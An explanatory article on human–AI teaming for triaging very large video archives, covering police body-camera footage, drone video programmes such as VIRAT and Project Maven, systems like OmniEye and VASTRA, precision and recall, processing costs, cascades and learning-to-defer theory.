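# Human–AI teaming for searching very large video archives

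## Why large video archives need triage, and the terms used to measure it

Human–AI teaming for video search divides the work between software and people who have more footage than they can watch. The software goes through the whole archive and selects a small part, which a person watches to decide what it shows. This selection is a form of triage, which means sorting material by how much it deserves a person's attention when people can't watch all of it.

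A petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. At 5 megabits a second, it holds 1.6 billion seconds of video, or about 444,000 hours. One viewer working 1,800 hours a year would need about 247 years to watch it all. At 10 megabits a second, the same petabyte holds half as many hours. ProPublica reported in February 2024 that Axon, the largest US provider of police cameras and of storage for their footage, held more than 100 petabytes, up from around 6 terabytes in 2016, and that this was enough for more than 5,000 years of high-definition video. Those figures also imply about 5 megabits a second. In Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the chief executive says the company's body cameras have recorded over 60 million hours, which is more than 33,000 years of full-time viewing. That is the company's own count, and it may not match the amount still in storage.

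Annotating video by hand can also take longer than watching it. The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute in California keeps a multi-petabyte archive of deep-sea images and video, and an hour of that video can take two to three hours or more to annotate, according to *DeepSea MOT* (2025).

### Who holds such archives

ProPublica found that police departments store most of their camera footage without anyone ever watching it. Supervisors who do search it want to know when officers used force, pursued or frisked someone, or muted their cameras. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* describes how Princeton researchers had students mark public footage for four actions: an officer running, handcuffing someone, drawing a weapon or giving medical attention.

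Human rights groups search video for evidence of abuse. Human Rights Watch's *Brazil* (2026) presents an investigation of a police operation in Rio de Janeiro in October 2025 in which 122 people died. The material included 4,400 hours of body-camera footage, which would take one viewer nearly two and a half years of work to watch. The organisation ran several of its own machine learning models on the data, and researchers then reviewed the results by hand. The footage contained none of the killings, so no search method could have found them there.

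Scientists search video for organisms and their behaviour. The Monterey Bay institute's database holds over 11 million annotations from 37 years of deep-sea imagery. Online platforms look for videos that break their rules. YouTube removed more than 20.7 million in the second half of 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Center*.

### VIRAT and Project Maven

Intelligence agencies faced this problem early because drones gave them more video than their analysts could follow. In 2008 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, invited proposals for a search system. DARPA's *Video and Image Retrieval and Analysis Tool (VIRAT)* (2008) describes analysts who narrowed a search by time, place and a few old notes, then fast-forwarded through the recordings. This was so laborious that "very few archived videos are ever reviewed". DARPA wanted a system that could search thousands of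 hours in minutes for activities such as digging, loading a vehicle or evading a checkpoint. Over three phases, the system had to find 85, then 90, then 95 percent of the instances of an activity, with 8, then 4, then 2 false alarms an hour, in test archives of 2, 20 and 200 hours. The software company Kitware (2008) announced that it had won a first-phase contract of $6.7 million against 19 competitors. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Video analysis tools for fast retrieval from petabyte-scale video archives* (2010) reports that DARPA awarded Kitware another $11 million two years later. At 5 megabits a second, a petabyte holds more than 2,000 times as much video as the largest test archive DARPA had planned.

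The backlog remained on 26 April 2017, when Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, founded Project Maven with a two-page memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Maven later grew into a much broader intelligence and targeting system, but its first task was to augment or automate the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State, beginning with algorithms that detect objects, classify them and raise alerts. Breaking Defense (2017) described a flood of incoming video that was overwhelming human analysts. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* mentions millions of hours of video and an initial list of 38 classes of object. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as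 much work. Even an analyst three times as fast would need 82 years to watch a petabyte of video, so people searching an archive of that size have to leave nearly all of it unwatched.

### The basic terms

Software usually cuts a recording into *clips*, short segments of fixed length, and scores each clip as one unit. In *OmniEye*, Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, which they built with the police department of Rochester, New York. Their clips last 30 seconds and overlap by 5 seconds so that a cut does not separate an event from its context. With the overlap, an hour of footage gives 144 clips instead of 120.

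The system uses a *vision-language model*, an AI model that takes images or video along with text and answers in text (this one also takes sound). For each clip, the model receives 30 still frames, the audio and written instructions. It returns a description, one of three categories from "Boring" to "Must absolutely watch", and a score from 0 to 1 for how unusual the clip is. Users can tell a vision-language model in ordinary words what to look for, whereas detectors like those Maven began with work from a fixed list of objects.

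A clip is *relevant* if a person who watches it judges that it contains what the search is for, and this judgment depends a good deal on the person. Keita and colleagues gave the same 500 clips to two trained annotators, neither of whom saw the model's output. One marked 278 as worth reviewing and the other marked 59. The first annotator also marked 56 of those 59, so the two seem to have ranked the footage similarly but set different thresholds. Two annotators can't show how a larger group would divide, but their disagreement shows that a search needs a written definition of relevance before anyone can measure how well it works.

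The *base rate* is the share of all clips that are relevant. In the Rochester sample it was 55.6 percent by one annotator's judgement and 11.8 percent by the other's. The holder of a large archive has to estimate the base rate. According to its *Transparency Report*, Google samples views on YouTube, has reviewers judge the videos, and calculates the share of views that went to videos that broke the rules. This is a base rate for views, so a popular video counts for more than an obscure one. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company removed less than 1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter. That figure is not a base rate, because it leaves out items that broke the rules and stayed up, and includes items removed by mistake.

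The *threshold* is the score above which the system sends a clip to a person. Clips above it are *flagged*. Clips below it are *unflagged*, and in the ordinary course of work nobody watches them. Two measures describe the result:

- *Recall* is the share of relevant clips that the search finds.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged clips that are relevant.

In the Rochester data, precision and recall both depend on which annotator judges the clips. If a reviewer had watched only the 168 clips that the model placed above "Boring", precision would have been 78 percent by the first annotator's standard. Recall would have been 47 percent, because the model placed 147 of her 278 clips in "Boring". By the second annotator's standard, precision would have been about 20 percent and recall about 58 percent. Keita and colleagues therefore call the category unsafe as a filter and use it only to decide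 which clips reviewers see first.

Older documents use other names for these measures. DARPA called recall in an archive search the "probability of detection". Its "false alarm rate" is the number of wrong items returned per hour of footage. Unlike precision, this rate doesn't depend on how many correct items are returned.

### A worked example

A hypothetical archive holds 1,000,000 separate 30-second clips, or 8,333 hours of video. Of these clips, 1,000 are relevant, so the base rate is 0.1 percent. A model finds 90 percent of the relevant clips and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest.

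| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 19,980 | 20,880 |
| Unflagged | 100 | 979,020 | 979,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The figures are invented, but they fall within the range that system builders have aimed for. The model makes 2.4 wrong flags per hour of footage, so for a single type of event it would have met DARPA's second-phase accuracy targets and come close to the third-phase targets.

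The flagged clips last 174 hours, a 48-fold reduction from the whole archive. Watching them full-time would take a little over four weeks, compared with more than four and a half years for the whole archive. Olga Russakovsky, who led the Princeton research, told Princeton Engineering that AI can cut review time a hundredfold or more.

Precision is only 4.3 percent, so a reviewer sees about 22 irrelevant clips for every relevant one. This follows mostly from the base rate. Irrelevant clips outnumber relevant ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces far more wrong flags than there are relevant clips to find. If 10 percent of the archive were relevant, the model would flag 90,000 clips correctly and 18,000 wrongly at the same error rates, for a precision of 83 percent. Precision measured on a test set where relevant clips are common is therefore a poor guide for a buyer whose archive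 contains few.

Accuracy, the share of clips on which the model is right, is misleading here. The model in the example is right on 98.0 percent of clips, but a program that never flagged a clip would be right on 99.9 percent and find nothing. Keita and colleagues make the same point about their own data, where a system that called every clip "Boring" would match the stricter annotator 88.2 percent of the time.

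Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose that a lower threshold raised recall to 95 percent and the share of irrelevant clips wrongly flagged to 5 percent. The reviewers would then have 50,900 clips to watch, which would take 424 hours. They would find 50 more relevant clips but spend 250 more hours watching, or five hours per additional clip, compared with under 12 minutes for each of the first 900. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on what the clips show. Five hours is easier to justify for the only recording of a death in custody than for one more sighting of a common fish.

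### Wrong flags and misses

Reviewing the flagged clips reveals only one of the two kinds of error in the table. A reviewer who opens one of the 19,980 wrongly flagged clips sees that nothing is there. Each of these errors takes half a minute to check, and by the end of the job the team knows its precision exactly. The other 100 errors are relevant clips that were not flagged, and they remain among the 979,120 clips that nobody has opened.

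Reviewers can't tell from the finished review how many relevant clips the archive holds. If it had held 1,800 instead of 1,000, and the model had found the same 900, recall would have been 50 percent instead of 90 percent. The reviewers would still have watched the same number of clips and reported the same precision.

DARPA planned for analysts to mark retrieved clips as good or bad examples so that the system could refine the search. These marks can teach a model a lot about its false alarms, but analysts can't mark a type of event that the model never retrieves, so the model may keep missing it. DARPA's remedy for false alarms, ranking the results so that the best matches come first, also works only on clips that the system has retrieved.

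Claims of complete coverage can be misleading. The police department of Paterson, New Jersey, bought software that analyses the sound from body cameras, and its strategic plan promised to "review 100% of body worn camera footage", as ProPublica reported. The software may well process every recording, but supervisors still see only what it flags, and the 100% figure doesn't measure recall, the share of relevant footage that gets flagged.

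A reviewer can still find an incident when the model misses some of its clips. A five-minute struggle spans ten clips, and a reviewer who opens one of them can watch the others. A weapon visible for two seconds may appear in only one clip. The misses that matter most are therefore likely to be brief events, or kinds of event that the model handles badly throughout.

A complaint or written report sometimes leads back to a relevant clip that the model missed. Otherwise, someone has to watch unflagged footage to find the misses. In the example, about one unflagged clip in 9,800 is relevant, so a person choosing clips at random would watch about 82 hours of footage, on average, to find one. Estimating the total number of misses from a random sample requires careful planning. There may also be little time to look. Most US police departments discard recordings after 90 days unless they belong to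 an investigation, according to Police Executive Research Forum figures that Princeton Engineering cites, and an unflagged clip is unlikely to belong to one.

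## How software turns footage into a list for reviewers

Before a reviewer sees a clip, software samples it, describes it, stores the description and compares that description with a query. Each step discards some of the information in the footage. OmniEye, the system that Keita and colleagues built with the Rochester police, is a good example because they published the settings for almost every step. Suppose that in one recording an officer draws a pistol and puts it away two seconds later.

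### One clip's path through OmniEye

OmniEye's clips overlap by five seconds, so at least one contains the whole two seconds with the pistol. For longer events, clip length also matters. In *Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage*, Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues (2026) divided 15 Rochester incident videos into 10-second windows and labelled 428 of them. The setting or level of activity changed partway through 14 percent of the labelled windows. A foot pursuit typically filled one window, so it would take up about a third of a 30-second clip.

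OmniEye keeps the sound and one frame per second of the roughly 30 that the cameras in the Srbinovska study recorded. If the camera was pointing at the pistol, the pistol should appear in two of the remaining frames.

The frames and sound go together into Gemma 4 12B, a vision-language model that anyone can download. Many jurisdictions forbid police to send such footage to outside companies, so the model runs on the department's own hardware. It can run on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The model is instructed to report only what the pictures and sound support, and to mark everything else as not determinable.

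The model returns a record with fixed fields for the category, the unusualness score, descriptions of the pictures and the sound, a transcript with labelled speakers, keywords, and yes-or-no entries such as physical contact or a drawn weapon. Another field records when picture and sound disagree, as when someone shouts in a calm-looking scene. Separate detectors for pictures and sound might each flag nothing unusual in that clip.

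At this point nobody has asked a question, so the record describes the clip in general terms. OmniEye stores it in a database, and later searches run on the records instead of the footage. A reviewer can filter them by field, for instance to get every clip with a drawn weapon after the twelfth minute, and can search the text by keyword. OmniEye ranks text matches with BM25, a standard formula in text search:

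score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

The sum runs over the words t in query q, f is the number of times a word occurs in record d, and L is the length of the record divided by the average length. OmniEye sets k₁ to 1.2 and b to 0.75. IDF(t), which gives rare words more weight, equals ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1), where n of the N records contain the word. The Rochester test produced 17,096 records. A word found in 10 of them would have a weight of 7.4, and a word found in half of them would have 0.7. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. In a record of average length, ten mentions count for slightly less than twice as much as one. A record that contains none of the query's words scores zero.

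Reviewers can also put a question in ordinary language to an *agent*, a program in which a language model chooses each step and calls other software to carry it out. Keita and colleagues give an invented example in which a reviewer asks whether any officer drew a firearm during a shift. The agent filters for drawn weapons, searches for words such as "gun" and "holster", and gets nine candidate clips. It then runs the model again on the frames and sound of the top six to check whether someone draws a firearm and who. The result is yes for four clips, no for one and unsure for one. The agent drafts an answer that cites five clips, one of which it never re-examined, so the software deletes that citation and the sentence that depended on it.

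Under OmniEye's re-examination rule, the final answer may cite only those clips from the agent's draft that the agent has examined again for the current question. The rule compensates for the general wording of the stored records and stops the agent from citing footage based on a search result alone. It can't guarantee that the model is right, because the same model writes the records and re-examines the clips, and it may mistake the same object for a pistol both times.

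In the last step, the reviewer gets a ranked list, or a short answer in which each citation opens the 30 seconds of footage behind it. Worring, Zahálka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multimedia and Visual Analytics in the Agentic Era* that such systems should show which source they used and why, so that the user can check the source directly. In OmniEye, officers can also correct any field of a record. The software saves each correction separately, notes it in an audit log and leaves the model's original output unchanged.

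### Descriptions, embeddings and agents

OmniEye describes the whole archive in advance. It does most of the computing once, so each later text search takes very little, and a reviewer can read the record to see why a clip matched. However, a search by keyword or field finds only what the model recorded.

Embedding search does without the written description. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a picture or a text, in such a way that items with similar content get similar lists. Koksal, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *AiSearch*, describe a system of this kind from A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency. It samples frames from each video, computes an embedding for each frame and stores it in an index. When a user types "a woman stealing in a supermarket", the same model turns those words into an embedding, and the software ranks the frames by cosine similarity:

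cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (|q| × |v|)

The cosine similarity of the lists q and v is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The index is small compared with the footage. If the software indexes one frame a second and stores 384 four-byte numbers per frame, the index for a petabyte of video would take about 2.5 terabytes.

Users of AiSearch can refine a search by marking results. After a thumbs-up, the software combines the original words with the chosen frame to make a new query. After a thumbs-down, it removes the frame and any other result whose similarity to that frame exceeds 0.95. Clicking a frame starts the video slightly before that moment, so the reviewer can see what led up to it.

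Some systems combine descriptions and embeddings. *VideoSEAL* (2026) cuts video into 16-second clips, has a model write one to three sentences about each, and computes embeddings from those sentences. A search for "gun" can then find a description that uses only the word "pistol", but the embeddings don't make it easier to find an object that the description leaves out.

An agent can search either kind of index several times, changing its query based on what it finds. In *Visual Agentic Memory* (2026), the agent has a fixed number of turns in which it can search, inspect footage, summarise or answer. It searches both written summaries and frame embeddings, and relies mainly on inspecting footage to avoid unsupported answers. *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?* (2026) describes a team of agents built for video search competition tasks. The agents record their observations in a shared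 store and use it to plan further searches.

*VASTRA* (Tyagi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on 40 queries over 229 short videos totaling 2.6 hours. All the methods used the same written summaries. The ranking score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant videos appear nearer the top of the list.

| Method | Seconds per query | Cost per query | Ranking score | Relevant videos in top 20 |
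|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search of the summaries | 0.1 | under $0.0001 | 0.537 | 83.4% |
| Language model also scores the summaries (VASTRA-Fast) | 4.2 | $0.0044 | 0.599 | 83.4% |
| Agent that can also inspect footage | 51.2 | $0.0458 | 0.649 | 83.4% |
| Agent that can also search the index itself | 81.0 | $0.1007 | 0.551 | 83.4% |

Inspecting the footage improved the order of the list considerably but didn't bring in more relevant videos, because the later steps only rearranged the 20 candidates that embedding search had picked for each query. The agent that could run its own searches cost the most and ranked videos little better than embedding search alone. Tyagi and colleagues attribute this to the many extra videos its broad searches pulled in.

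Agents can also give different results for the same query. When the researchers repeated queries, the rankings from the agent that inspected footage had an average correlation of 0.76, where 1 means the same order every time. Embedding search scores did not vary. A reviewer who later has to show how a clip was found would have reason to prefer a method with repeatable results.

The test collection was also tiny. Twenty videos made up 9 percent of it, whereas a petabyte contains more than 50 million clips. In a large archive, far more clips could outrank a relevant one and push it out of the top 20, so the 83 percent is weak evidence of what the same method would find there.

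### Cascades

A *cascade* is a chain of models in which a fast one discards most clips and a slower one examines the rest. Kang, Emmons and colleagues (2017) built an influential early example, *NoScope*, to find buses, cars or people in video from fixed cameras. They first ran YOLOv2, a general object detector, on part of the footage, then used its output to train a much smaller model that could recognise only one type of object from one camera.

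On the remaining footage, a simple program compared each frame with an earlier one and reused the earlier label if little had changed. The small model scored the other frames. The system recorded no bus if the score was below a low threshold, and a bus if it was above a high threshold. It sent only the frames with scores in between to YOLOv2. The best thresholds varied widely between cameras, with the low one ranging from 0.0000002 to 0.128, so a setting that worked at one junction could fail at another.

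NoScope ran at 265 to 15,500 times playback speed and lost 1 to 5 percent in accuracy. Accuracy here means agreement with YOLOv2, so a bus that both systems missed counted as correct. The speeds exclude decoding, which unpacks compressed video into pictures. One decoder on the researchers' graphics card handled 4,000 small frames a second, or about 133 times playback speed. At that rate, decoding a petabyte would take 139 days, however fast the analysis was. The method works poorly on footage from police body cameras because the comparison between frames requires a still camera.

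Newer cascades keep this structure but accept queries in ordinary language. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) describes the same arrangement in systems that filter text documents. A small model scores every document, and the system uses a sample to set two thresholds. Statistical methods can limit the expected losses, but only if the sample resembles the rest of the archive.

VASTRA uses a language model to split a query into a main condition and secondary ones, and to score each candidate video's written summary from 0 to 10. A video with an overall score of 8 or more goes straight to the top ranks. If the main condition scores at least 7 but a secondary one scores between 3 and 7, a vision-language model examines the footage. The other candidates mostly keep the rank based on their summaries. If this procedure would select no footage for examination, fallback rules select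 some. Without these rules, the ranking score fell from 0.62 to 0.55.

### What it costs to process a petabyte

A petabyte of video recorded at 5 megabits a second holds 53.3 million 30-second clips. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly four vision-language models could answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether a frame shows fighting, about every second of surveillance video. On average, the models took between 14 and 55 minutes to process 156 minutes of video, and the model they rated highest took 23 minutes. At that rate, one machine would need about 65,000 hours, or 7.4 years, to answer a single question about a petabyte of video, and a hundred machines would need 27 days. The 85 percent reduction in review time that Cavasin and colleagues report compares processing time with playback time and leaves out the hours that people then spend on the flagged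 frames.

Writing full descriptions takes much longer. On a single 16-gigabyte graphics card, OmniEye's model produces about 9 tokens, or word fragments, a second. A technique that reuses wording from the previous clip makes processing 1.48 times as fast. At that faster rate, a 500-token record would take about 37 seconds to write, but each clip adds only 25 seconds of new footage. One card would need about 76 years for a petabyte, not counting the time to read the frames. Agencies with larger cards can process several clips at once.

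Published prices give another estimate for archives whose footage may be sent to an outside service. Google charges $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. Google Cloud lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at $2 and $12. A user reported in *Media Resolution*, on Google's developer forum, that a second of video came to about 70 tokens, or about 280 at high resolution. The table assumes that Flash-Lite works at the lower resolution and Pro at the higher, and that a score takes 10 tokens and a description 500.

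| Method | Reading the video | Writing the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model scores every clip | $33,600 | $1,300 | $35,000 |
| Cheap model describes every clip | $33,600 | $66,700 | $100,000 |
| Costly model describes every clip | $896,000 | $320,000 | $1,216,000 |
| Cascade: cheap model scores every clip, costly model describes 5 percent | $78,400 | $17,300 | $96,000 |

The cascade costs about a thirteenth as much as running the costly model on every clip. Its cost per clip is c₁ + p × c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and costly models and p is the share of clips passed on. Running the cheap model costs $35,000 regardless of p. Raising p from 5 to 10 percent would add about $61,000 and give the costly model another 2.7 million clips to check, which may be worth the money in a search where a miss is serious.

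These estimates are rough. An April 2025 post, *How does Gemini process videos?*, quotes Google documentation that put a second of video at about 300 tokens, which would more than quadruple the cheap model's reading cost. Google also bills for any tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The table leaves out the costs of instruction text, storage, staff and file transfer. Transferring the files would take at least 50,000 uploads at the 20-gigabyte limit given in Google's *Video understanding*.

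Reading accounts for almost three quarters of the expensive model's cost, and several methods try to reduce how much it reads. *Perceive Once, Escalate on Demand* (2026) describes a method in which a smaller model builds a compact memory for the large one, so that the large model doesn't have to process the video from the start. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* reports that a new mode, which loads only the parts of a video the model needs, uses up to 88 percent fewer tokens.

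Even the most expensive method in the table is cheap compared with human viewing. One person would need 247 working years to watch the petabyte, so the method's $1.2 million cost comes to less than $5,000 per working year. An organisation that can afford to have people watch even a small part of the archive can probably afford to have a model process all of it. Processing the footage again for every new question is harder to afford, which is the main economic argument for building an index once.

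### Where a relevant clip can be lost

A relevant clip is found only if every step keeps it, so losses compound. If sampling, description, first-stage selection and the reviewer's reading each kept 95 percent of the relevant clips that reached them, the search would find about 81 percent.

Sampling can miss an event altogether. At one frame a second, an event that lasts 0.4 seconds has a 60 percent chance of falling between two frames. The Google documentation quoted in *How does Gemini process videos?* warns that fast action may lose detail at this rate. Google's newer mode can resample a chosen stretch at a higher rate, according to PPC Land, but something has to flag that stretch first. Cavasin and colleagues cite a method that samples even less. It looks for scene changes and examines only the stretches between them, which cut the number of model queries on a test set from 146,449 to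 5,340.

A higher frame rate can't recover detail lost to darkness, blur or an obstruction. Srbinovska and colleagues found that these problems made the setting unrecognisable in 19 percent of their labelled windows. A third of those windows contained intense, irregular movement, compared with 8 percent of windows in clear outdoor settings. The sample covers only 15 incidents, but the link is plausible because a struggle can easily cover or shake a camera worn on the chest. The footage that is hardest to describe may therefore contain a disproportionate share of what police reviewers want to find.

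The written description is another weak point. A model's description of a 30-second conversation in a doorway may omit a pistol that is visible for two seconds, and Tyagi and colleagues note that summaries often omit brief events. If the record mentions only "a dark object in his hand", a search for "gun" or "holster" won't match it. OmniEye offers other routes to the clip, including the yes-or-no fields and the unusualness score, but the model produces all of them in a single pass. If it failed to recognise the pistol, several of them may fail too. The model might recognise the pistol if it re-examined the clip, but the agent chooses clips to re-examine by searching the stored records, so it may not choose this one.

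In a cascade, a clip that the low-compute model rejects never reaches the high-compute one. Tyagi and colleagues saw this in simple cascades that inspected only the ten highest-ranked videos. When a summary left out a subtle sight or sound, the relevant video dropped to between 11th and 20th place, so the high-compute model never processed it. How a system splits a query can cause similar losses. Checking each part separately helped with queries about several people or a sequence of events, but for single actions it reduced the ranking score from 0.74 to 0.32, because one wrong judgment about a minor detail could lower the right video's rank.

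Clips on the list can also go unwatched. In the VASTRA test, a reviewer who stopped after 20 results would have missed about a sixth of the relevant videos, even in a collection of only 229. AiSearch's thumbs-down can hide frames the reviewer has never seen because they resemble a rejected one. OmniEye's agent can re-examine at most six clips per question, which left three of the nine candidates unchecked in the firearm example. An eight-hour shift has about 1,150 clips, so the agent could report that no officer had drawn a weapon after re-examining at most about half a percent of them.

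## What theory says about dividing the work

The number of relevant clips a search misses depends partly on which clips people watch and whether they watch them before or after the model makes its selection. *A Survey on Human-AI Collaboration with Large Foundation Models* (Vats, Nizam and colleagues, 2026) lists general patterns of collaboration such as augmentation, handoff of control and supervision. For video archives, five more specific arrangements cover most of the options.

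### Five arrangements

The model can act as a filter that discards most of the archive, while a person checks the remaining clips. In the earlier worked example, which had 1,000 relevant clips among a million, this cut viewing from 8,333 hours to 174. A person confirms every reported clip, which matters if a clip could lead to someone losing a job or going to prison, but nobody watches the clips the model discards.

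The model can instead rank the clips, and a person works down the list, changes the query and stops when they have enough. The ranking only has to be roughly right. This approach suits an investigator who needs one good recording of an event, but is less suited to finding every relevant clip, because it's hard to tell when to stop. If 1 percent of the clips at some point in the list are relevant, a reviewer who watches 120 of them in an hour still has a 30 percent chance of finding nothing.

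In a third arrangement, the model and a person review the same clips independently, and the organisation keeps whatever either finds. This gives the highest recall, but because the person has to watch everything, it is practical only for a small part of a large archive, such as all the footage from the hour around a death.

With deferral, the machine accepts or rejects the clear cases and hands the rest to a person. Unlike a filter, it can accept a clip as relevant without review. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of Facebook, where an algorithm handled easily detectable violations and human moderators screened the rest.

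Finally, the machine can classify every clip while people audit a random sample. This makes sense when individual errors do little harm and the totals matter most, as in a count of common fish. The audit measures errors but corrects very few, because missed clips are rare among the unflagged ones.

### When a clip is worth a person's time

Let p be the probability that a clip is relevant, c the cost of reviewing it and M the cost of missing it if it is relevant. Leaving the clip unwatched costs p × M on average. If reviewers always recognise a relevant clip, sending it to one costs c. The organisation should therefore send the clip when p × M is greater than c, or

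p > c / M

If a reviewer is paid $30 an hour, a 30-second clip costs $0.25 to review. If missing a relevant clip costs $250, a clip is worth reviewing when its probability of being relevant is above 0.25 / 250 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

Mozannar and Sontag trace a closely related rule to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. If the penalty for declining is a fixed fraction of the penalty for an error, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below that fraction. Here the fraction is 0.001, so the machine should dismiss a clip only if it is at least 99.9 percent sure that doing so is correct.

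The base rate in the worked example is also 0.001, so without a model every clip would be exactly at the threshold. Watching the whole archive would cost $250,000, the same as missing all 1,000 relevant clips. The model splits the clips into a flagged group, of which 4.3 percent are relevant, and an unflagged group, of which 0.01 percent are. Reviewing only the flagged group costs $5,220 and the 100 misses cost $25,000, for a total of $30,220.

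The rule applies to the next clip that a lower threshold would add, so the average precision of the flagged clips can mislead. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold added 30,020 clips, of which 50 were relevant. That is about one in 600, which is still above the cutoff of one in a thousand. Viewing the extra clips costs about $7,500 and avoids $12,500 in misses, so the lower threshold is better even though precision falls from 4.3 to 1.9 percent.

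If reviewers recognise only a share r of the relevant clips they see, the threshold becomes c / (r × M). With r at 70 percent, it rises to 0.0014. Each review is worth less when reviewers are less reliable, so it makes sense to send them slightly fewer clips.

When a miss is very costly, the rule may require more viewing than reviewers can do. At $25,000 a miss, even the average unflagged clip in the example would be worth reviewing. An organisation with a fixed number of reviewer hours should then start with the most probable clips and continue until the hours run out. The point at which reviewers stop implies a dollar value for a miss. If they stop at clips with a 1 percent chance of being relevant, the organisation is acting as if a miss cost no more than $25.

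### Serial and parallel reading

Suppose that the machine catches 90 percent of relevant clips and a person catches 70 percent of those they watch, and that their errors are independent. In a serial arrangement, where the machine filters and the person checks, a clip has to pass both:

0.9 × 0.7 = 63 percent

In a parallel arrangement, both read the whole archive, and the search loses a clip only if both miss it:

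1 − (0.1 × 0.3) = 97 percent

In the worked example, the parallel search finds 970 relevant clips instead of 630, but it requires 8,333 hours of viewing instead of 174. That is 24 more hours for each additional clip, or about $720 at $30 an hour, so the extra viewing is worth the money only if missing a clip costs more than that.

The 97 percent figure also counts a clip as found when either reader flags it. Someone still has to separate the machine's 900 correct flags from its 19,980 wrong ones, and the person has already overlooked 270 of the 900. If another reviewer with the same 70 percent catch rate checks the machine's flags that the first person rejected, that reviewer will recover about 189 of the 270, bringing the confirmed total to 889.

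Having two people independently check only the flagged clips takes much less viewing time. Together they recognise 91 percent of the relevant clips they see, so the search finds 0.9 × 0.91 = 82 percent, or 819 clips, in 348 hours of viewing. The second reviewer adds 189 clips for less than an hour of extra viewing per clip. Adding more reviewers cannot raise the share found above 90 percent, because the filter has already discarded the other 100 relevant clips.

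These figures depend on the errors being independent, which is unlikely. Darkness, blur and a hand over the lens make a clip harder for both a model and a person. A model trained on human labels may also learn to miss what the labellers missed.

Suppose that 80 percent of relevant clips are clear and 20 percent are dark. The machine catches 97.5 percent of the clear clips and 60 percent of the dark ones, while the person catches 80 percent and 30 percent. Their overall catch rates are still 90 and 70 percent. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss 0.5 percent of the clear clips and 28 percent of the dark ones. Parallel reading then finds 94 percent of the relevant clips instead of 97, which doubles the number missed from 30 to 60 per 1,000. Of those 60 clips, 56 are dark.

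The table shows how the results change with the overlap while the machine's catch rate stays at 90 percent and the person's at 70.

| Share of the machine's misses that the person would also miss | Parallel: either finds the clip | Serial: filter, then person |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent errors) | 97% | 63% |
| 60% (the example with dark clips) | 94% | 66% |
| 100% | 90% | 70% |

If the person misses every clip that the machine misses, the person adds nothing to the machine's 90 percent, despite watching the entire archive. A second reviewer is therefore most useful when they make different mistakes from the first. The serial search, however, does better as the overlap in mistakes increases, because the person would have missed more of the clips that the filter discards. An organisation can measure this overlap only by having the person and the machine review the same clips, without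 either seeing the other's answers first.

### Learning to defer

The cost rule depends mainly on how likely a clip is to be relevant. *Learning to defer* also compares how likely the machine and the person are to judge it correctly. Using past cases with known answers and human decisions, the model learns both to answer and to decide when a person should answer instead.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argued that organisations should decide case by case what to automate, instead of comparing the average accuracy of people and machines. Let g(x) be the machine's expected error on case x, and f(x, k) the human error when people spend k units of effort on it. The organisation divides the cases into a set S for the machine and a set T for people, and tries to minimise

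Σ g(x) over S + Σ f(x, k) over T

without exceeding its total budget of human effort. As a practical shortcut, Raghu and colleagues ranked cases by f(x, k) − g(x), gave the machine those with the highest scores and divided the human effort evenly among the rest.

They tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5 percent of the images and the algorithm on about 4 percent. Dividing the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5 percent, even though the doctors were more accurate than the algorithm on only about 5 percent of the images. Part of the gain came from giving the remaining images to more doctors, like adding a second reviewer for flagged clips. Ranking the images by actual error rates worked much better than ranking them by predicted ones, so poor predictions of who would be wrong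 limited the result.

Mozannar and Sontag worked out the best rule when all errors cost the same. The machine should defer when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the machine's chance of being right with its best answer. The person can have the advantage even over an excellent model, because the person may have information that the model lacks. To train such a system, they add "defer" to the possible answers and minimise

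loss = −log q(y) − 1[m = y] × log q(defer)

Here q is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, y is the correct answer and m is the person's answer. The term 1[m = y] equals 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise, so training encourages deferral only on examples the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the best solution to this training problem follows the best deferral rule.

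They also explain why the model and the deferral rule should be trained together. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the model can separate the answers only with a straight line. The person is always right about the larger group. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and is likely to fit neither. When trained with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the person and fit only the smaller one.

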